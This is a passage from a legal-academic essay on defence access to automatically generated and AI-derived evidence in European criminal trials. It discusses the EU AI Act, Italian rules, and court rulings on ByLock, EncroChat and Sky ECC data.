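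She also argues that EU data protection law has not solved the problem. The directive on police data, Directive 2016/680, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, but a face match is evidence, and the court makes the decision that harms the defendant. The directive lets people see data about themselves, but authorities may refuse access to protect an investigation. It also omits the right, found in the EU's general data protection regulation, to learn the logic of an automated decision. Palmiotto wants common European standards for acquiring digital evidence, especially when it crosses borders. Without them, she argues, the police trust whatever a service provider sends them, and the defence has to trust the police. Such standards would help ensure that the evidence is complete and correct, but they would help less when a trained model draws a bad conclusion from perfectly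 preserved data.

Roth's list is the most practical. She would give the defence:

- the program itself, so that an expert can run it with different inputs;
- the training or software needed to use it;
- an account of its assumptions, with the source code and earlier outputs where these are necessary to understand them;
- the data on which a learning system trained.

The first item matters most. Roth writes that the ability to experiment may be as important as the code. Changing one input and watching the result is the closest a lawyer can come to asking an expert a hypothetical question. This kind of access is also realistic, since the company behind TrueAllele, a DNA program, already lets defendants use it for a limited time without seeing the code. Other companies are less open. Defendants in the United States have reported that only law enforcement can attend some training courses on Cellebrite,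 a program for extracting data from phones.

Roth would not let a company withhold code as a trade secret when the code is material to a criminal case. That would remove one common obstacle, but the defence would still have to pay someone to read the code. She would therefore also guarantee access to experts and require developers to test their programs before any court sees the results. Advance testing spares defendants from each having to find the same fault.

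Lasagni and Contissa put even more emphasis on advance checks. Writing mainly about software that predicts risk, they propose that public authorities certify such systems before use and that independent auditors inspect the code, so that companies need not publish it. In serious cases, they also think the defendant should have the right on appeal to a repeat assessment by a second system from a different manufacturer. They borrow the idea from aviation, which uses several different systems for the same task to reduce the risk of failure.

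The proposal would suit face recognition well. If the second system found no match, the defence would have a concrete reason for doubt, which it usually lacks. It could get this at little cost and without understanding either program. But agreement between the systems would be weaker evidence than it seems, because two systems trained on similar photographs may make the same mistake. The judge would also need to know how each system performs on images like the one in dispute before deciding which result to rely on.

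### What the AI Act and Italian law provide

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies uses of AI by risk. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains that the Act treats law-enforcement systems as high-risk in principle and imposes duties on the companies that provide them and the bodies that deploy them. Some of those duties produce material that a defence expert would want. Providers must ensure that high-risk systems can log events automatically, and must tell deployers how accurate the systems are. But the Act directs this information to deployers and regulators, so a defendant still depends on national disclosure rules to get it.

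Quattrocolo made a related criticism in a January 2025 article. According to Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, she objected that the Act is aimed mainly at the market and not at the institutions responsible for protecting fundamental rights. Galgani also quotes Pollicino and Paolucci, who observed that the proposed framework contained no explicit procedural remedy and left member states to create one. Article 86 of the final text does provide a right to an explanation when a deployer takes certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. But Palmiotto's objection to the police data directive applies here too, because a face match is evidence, not a decision.

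The Act's coverage is also uneven. A deepfake detector that police use on evidence may count as high-risk, according to the University of Groningen's *AI adrift between regulation and implementation of AI in criminal procedure*. The relevant category covers systems intended for law enforcement, so it does not include an ordinary smart refrigerator merely because its log is used in a murder trial. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for law enforcement and the courts to December 2027 at the latest.

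Italy passed an AI statute, Law 132/2025, in September 2025. Article 15 reserves to the judge all decisions on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The provision fits Quattrocolo's warning against treating machines as infallible, and counsel can cite it if a court simply adopts a program's conclusion. But it does not help the defence find out whether that conclusion is right. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* notes that the country has no single comprehensive framework for AI in criminal proceedings, although police and forensic scientists already use it. Investigators have used it mainly to identify suspects, according to Gibelli's *AI Act e procedimento penale italiano* (2026).

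The government has drafted more detailed rules for the police. Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which the Senate received for an opinion on 24 June 2026, would require qualified staff to review an AI result before it could affect anyone's legal position, and to document the review. If the decree takes effect as drafted, the defence could ask who checked a face match and what they looked at. Police training would also cover the errors and biases of biometric systems, which defence lawyers need to understand just as much.

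Under the draft, police would also need prior judicial authorisation, for up to fifteen days at a time, to use real-time face recognition in public places to prevent serious threats or find missing people, although they could start sooner in an emergency. Results obtained in breach of these conditions could not be used as evidence. This would protect people against unlawful surveillance, but it would not exclude an authorised match whose error rate is unknown. The decree might even make such a match harder to challenge, because a prosecutor could argue that the law now regulates face recognition and that Article 189 therefore no longer requires a hearing on it.

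## How courts have ruled when the defence was refused the underlying data

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights concern defendants who had seen the prosecution's evidence but could not get access to the electronic material behind it. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors had used a search program to pick documents out of a huge collection that the defence could not search. The Court rejected the complaint about access. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher based on data that neither he nor any independent expert had examined, and the Court upheld his complaint.

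### The search of the bank's files

*Einarsson* arose from the collapse of Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks, in October 2008. Shortly before the collapse, the bank had announced that a member of Qatar's royal family had bought 5 per cent of its shares. Investigators found that Kaupþing had itself lent the whole purchase price. The Icelandic courts convicted three of the bank's executives and a major investor of market manipulation. They also convicted the executives of breach of trust.

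The Special Prosecutor had seized data that included an estimated 20 million emails. The investigators searched it with a program called Clearwell, which returned every document containing the keywords they entered. Three rough searches produced about 776,000 "tagged" documents. The investigators searched and read through these to build an investigation file, and from that file they chose the roughly 6,300 pages that went to the trial court.

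The defendants received everything the prosecution put before the court, and could consult the investigation file and their own emails and recorded calls. They wanted to search the rest, or at least to have a list of the tagged documents, and in March 2013 they offered to accept a list of those that 15 search terms would find. The district court refused, on the ground that no such lists existed and the law did not oblige the prosecution to create them. To show why a search could matter, the defendants cited another prosecution arising from the crisis, in which they said the defence had discovered only by searching emails that a supposedly unsecured loan had been secured. The government would not discuss that case because it was on appeal.

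The European Court of Human Rights treated the full collection and the tagged documents differently. The full collection gave the prosecutors no advantage because they knew no more than the defence about what it contained, and a search of it by defendants who could not say what they were looking for would have been a "fishing expedition". But investigators had reviewed the tagged documents and decided which ones to leave out, without involving the defence or a judge. Further searches of these documents would have been fairly simple, and the Court considered that refusing to allow any would in principle raise an issue under Article 6(3)(b).

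The defendants still lost on this point, by six votes to one, because they had complained repeatedly to the prosecutors but had never formally asked a judge to order access or a new search. (They won on a separate ground, because the son of one of the Supreme Court judges had headed the bank's legal department.) Judge Pavli, who dissented, compared asking them to be specific to asking for the precise location of a needle in a haystack. He also pointed out that they had gone to court for lists based on search terms, which is very close to asking for a search. The dissent seems right about the lists, but the majority has a better case on the full collection, since people who had run the bank could presumably have suggested some names or dates to look for.

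*Einarsson* only marginally fits Quattrocolo's category of automatically generated evidence, because bankers wrote the emails and nobody offered Clearwell's results as proof. The program mattered because of the material it left out. The Court's reasoning about the full collection also poses a problem for her argument, as *Kress* does, because the Court sees no inequality to correct if neither side knows what the material contains.

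### The ByLock convictions

In September 2016, seven weeks after a failed military coup in Turkey, police arrested Yüksel Yalçınkaya, who taught at a state school in the city of Kayseri. The courts convicted him of belonging to the cleric Fetullah Gülen's organisation, which the authorities blamed for the coup. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app he said he had never heard of. According to the Turkish courts, only members of the organisation used it.

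Turkey's intelligence agency got into ByLock's main server in Lithuania in early 2016. It gave the police information about users by May but did not hand the raw data to prosecutors until December, three months after Yalçınkaya's arrest. Each user's details were scattered across different tables, so the authorities wrote a program to combine them. The police reports in Yalçınkaya's file gave a ByLock user number and the phone line to which the police had attributed it.

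The Turkish courts treated use of the app as proof of membership, so they convicted Yalçınkaya on an automatically generated record of his connections to it. That record fits Quattrocolo's definition much better than an ordinary intercepted message does. The courts had not read his messages, which reached the file only after his conviction was final.

The defendant asked for the raw data and for independent experts to examine them. The courts answered neither request, but they gave him all the reports they relied on and the phone-company records that the appeal court had obtained as a check. The appeal court also appointed an expert, who confirmed those records but looked only at material already in the file.

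The European Court of Human Rights saw too little reason to dispute that Yalçınkaya had used the ByLock app, and it did not conclude that the data were wrong. An earlier incident had shown that phone-company records could mislead, because a phone might connect to the ByLock server without its owner intending it. But Yalçınkaya's user number also appeared in the data from the server, and he had raised no concrete doubt about his own records.

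The European Court of Human Rights still found the trial unfair, by 16 votes to 1, according to its press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). A match between the raw data and the phone records did not by itself take away Yalçınkaya's rights over the raw data. The raw data also mattered to whether only members used ByLock, which the phone records could not show. Anyone could download the app from public app stores or websites for about two years, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Google's store alone. Yalçınkaya had told the Turkish courts that this weakened the claim of exclusive use, but they had not dealt with the point properly.

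The judgment does not, however, give defendants a right to the raw data. The Court accepted that Türkiye may have had good reasons for withholding them, such as the privacy of other users, and it repeated that Article 6 does not oblige a court to order an expert report whenever a party wants one. It objected that the Turkish courts never explained why the applicant could not have the data and never addressed how the intelligence agency had kept the data intact before December 2016. It also objected that the appeal court asked for his messages and then gave judgment without waiting for them. The Court held that national judges must subject the integrity and reliability of evidence to "the most searching scrutiny" when the defence cannot test it for itself.

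A more careful court could probably have met these requirements without giving Yalçınkaya the full database, by giving reasons for the refusal, having an independent expert examine the raw data, and letting him read and comment on his own decrypted messages before ruling. Christian Lödden, a German defence lawyer quoted in Computer Weekly, took the judgment to include a right to obtain raw data from hacked phone networks and check that the data are complete, which is more than the Court said. Statewatch's *ByLock prosecutions and the right to fair trial in Turkey* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the Court left crucial questions about digital evidence and Article 6 unanswered.

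The judgment gives Quattrocolo's first premise an example in which the defendant won, which *Schenk*, *Khan*, *Bykov* and *Svetina* did not. The Court also found a breach of Article 6 without finding one of Article 8, although Yalçınkaya had complained under both. It did not cite her in its reasoning on Article 6. She asks whether the defence could verify what the software did, while the Court mainly asked the narrower question of whether the judges had listened when the defence said it could not.

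The Court has since applied the ruling to large groups of applications. In July 2025, *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*, which covered 239 applications, again found an unfair trial and a breach of Article 7, the rule against punishment without law, according to the European Court of Human Rights' notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2025). Yeşil's *The ECtHR's Demirhan Judgment* (2025) treats the case as evidence of systemic failings in the Turkish courts. Four more judgments on 16 December 2025 covered 2,420 applications and found breaches of Article 7, Article 6(1) or both, according to TRNEWS's *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025). These figures show how many convictions rested on ByLock, but they do not represent thousands of separate rulings on digital evidence, because the Court was following its earlier decision.

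### Access to the data and access to the method

A defendant may want the raw data, which are the messages and logs as first captured, or the method a program used to capture them, decode them and tie them to a person. With the raw data, an expert can find out whether investigators left out messages or put them in the wrong order. But if the program failed to copy a reply from the phone, the reply will be missing from the raw data too, and the expert would need to understand the method, or have the phone itself, to suspect a gap. The method alone shows what could go wrong in general, but nothing about the conversation in dispute.

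*Yalçınkaya* was mostly about data. The closest Strasbourg authority on method is *Kartoyev and Others v. Russia* (2021), which the European Court of Human Rights guide cites on the technical details behind expert reports. The question of method has arisen most sharply in France, over the hacking of EncroChat.

EncroChat sold encrypted phones. In 2020 French investigators used malware to collect data from more than 66,000 users around the world, and police forces in other countries then asked for the data that concerned them. *EncroChat – A Judicial Chronology* (Lannier, 2026) traces the litigation. French defendants wanted to know how the investigators had obtained readable messages, but the state treated the technique as a national defence secret. The defence received judicial authorisations, reports on installing the malware, and transcripts that investigators had selected.

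In April 2022 France's Constitutional Council held that this was compatible with a fair trial. It noted that investigators could use such techniques only for a list of serious offences, that they had to seal the data, and that a court could ask for the secret information to be declassified. The head of the technical service also had to certify the "sincerity" of the decrypted results. Lannier observes that nobody has defined "sincerity". It might mean that the service left out nothing helpful to the accused, or only that it did not alter the data. Either way, the assurance comes from the service whose work the defence wants to check.

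The Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, then removed that assurance. In 2023 it held that the investigators had captured the EncroChat messages in readable form, so they had decrypted nothing and the rule requiring a certificate did not apply. It decided this after reviewing the file, including parts that the defence could not see. The ruling is among the closest examples in decided cases of what Quattrocolo means by opacity, because a defendant who believed that decryption had garbled a message would be told that nothing had been decrypted and could not check that either.

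### What the European courts have said about EncroChat

A court in Berlin referred its doubts about the data to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in case C-670/22 on 30 April 2024. German prosecutors had obtained the messages through European Investigation Orders, by which one EU state asks another for evidence. The Court of Justice held that a prosecutor could issue an order for data that France already possessed, and that Germany could not make the transfer depend on suspicion against each user or on first verifying the data's integrity.

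The ruling protects the defence at a later stage, by requiring the criminal court to disregard evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. This is a stronger remedy than anything in *Yalçınkaya*, because the Strasbourg court does not tell national courts which evidence to exclude. But, as Lannier stresses, national judges decide when to apply it, and a great deal depends on how they interpret "effectively". A defendant who has the transcript can explain what a message meant, but can say very little about whether the conversation is complete without the raw data or an account of the method. A judge who is satisfied with comments on what the messages meant will admit almost everything.

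The Strasbourg court has dealt with EncroChat only on a procedural point. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France*, two people facing prosecution in the United Kingdom complained about France's collection and transfer of the data. In September 2024 the Court declared their applications inadmissible because the applicants had not first used the remedies available in France. Lannier doubts that defendants abroad could have been expected to find those remedies, or that French courts would have accepted their claims.

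That doubt is now before the Court of Justice in litigation over Sky ECC, another encrypted phone network. On 16 September 2025 the French Court of Cassation asked it for a ruling in a case about people whose data France collected and other states used against them (C-625/25, *Prudniez*). Lannier's chronology, which runs to April 2026, records no answer. The reference concerns whether such people can challenge the operation in France, so a ruling in their favour would not necessarily give them access to the raw data.

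### The Estonian applications and the national courts

The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA) and Fair Trials make the broadest version of the defence's complaint in their 2026 intervention before the Strasbourg Court in *Gert Raal & Margus Reudolph v. Estonia*. The case concerns ANOM, a supposedly secure phone network that the FBI secretly ran. The US authorities received the messages through Lithuania, and other states then asked for the ones sent from their territory. The two organisations represent defence lawyers and campaign for fair trials. They expressly do not address the facts of the two applications, so their account of what happens in such trials is advocacy based on their members' experience.

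They argue that trial courts receive "a finished evidential product", a selection of decrypted messages without the underlying data or an account of how it was produced. In their view, this creates a "structural inequality of arms" that the defence cannot cure, however diligent it is. They also report that judges routinely require the defence to show concrete signs of error, which only further disclosure could reveal. When the evidence comes from another state, judges often answer objections by saying they trust that state's authorities.

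Governments have defended such refusals on several grounds. In *Yalçınkaya*, Türkiye told the European Court of Human Rights that disclosing the whole database would expose more than a hundred thousand other users and might damage investigations, that the raw data were unintelligible without special software, and that the applicant had not explained how they would have helped him. France relies on the need to keep police techniques secret. Privacy is a good reason not to give every defendant the entire database, but a poor reason to stop an independent expert from examining it under supervision. Secrecy is a more serious objection to revealing the method, because a technique may stop working once criminals understand it, but it hardly explains why a defendant should not see all the messages attributed to him.

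On trust between states, ECBA and Fair Trials accept that courts may normally presume that a foreign authority acted properly, as long as the defence can rebut the presumption. Someone resisting transfer to a foreign prison can cite public reports on its conditions. Nobody publishes reports on how a secret interception tool performed, so in these cases the defence can rebut the presumption only in theory. This is the interveners' best point. But they go beyond *Yalçınkaya* when they say that equality of arms requires the raw material to be available, since the Court accepted there that a state might legitimately withhold it.

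Some national courts have gone nearly as far as the interveners want. In January 2026 the provincial court in Valencia held that nobody could properly verify the Sky ECC data that were the sole and decisive evidence, and that a fair trial required giving the defence access to the raw data. The same month, a judge in Imperia, Italy, excluded EncroChat evidence because it had been filtered before it reached the trial and the defence could not analyse it further without the original data. In June a court in Catanzaro went less far, asking France to preserve the original evidence so that the defence could challenge it. ECBA and Fair Trials chose these decisions to support their case, but acknowledge that the general trend is to admit such evidence.

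*Raal and Reudolph* and *Isha v. Norway* were still undecided when the two organisations intervened. *Isha* is a Sky ECC case, and the Court had notified the Norwegian government of it in May 2026.

The phone-network cases only partly fit Quattrocolo's category of automatically generated evidence. As with any chat messages, her argument applies to how the messages were captured and attributed, not to what the users wrote. It is therefore of little use to a defendant who admits writing the messages and disputes only their meaning, unless he claims that other messages are missing.

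None of these judgments concerns a model that learned its rules from data. The European Court of Human Rights guide's discussion of expert and electronic evidence also lists no ruling on the use of such a model's output as proof of guilt. Among the Strasbourg judges in these cases, Judge Pavli comes closest to the subject. His dissent in *Einarsson* mentions predictive coding, in which a program learns from lawyers' choices which documents are likely to be relevant. Courts in England and Ireland had already approved its use in civil cases to select documents for lawyers to read.
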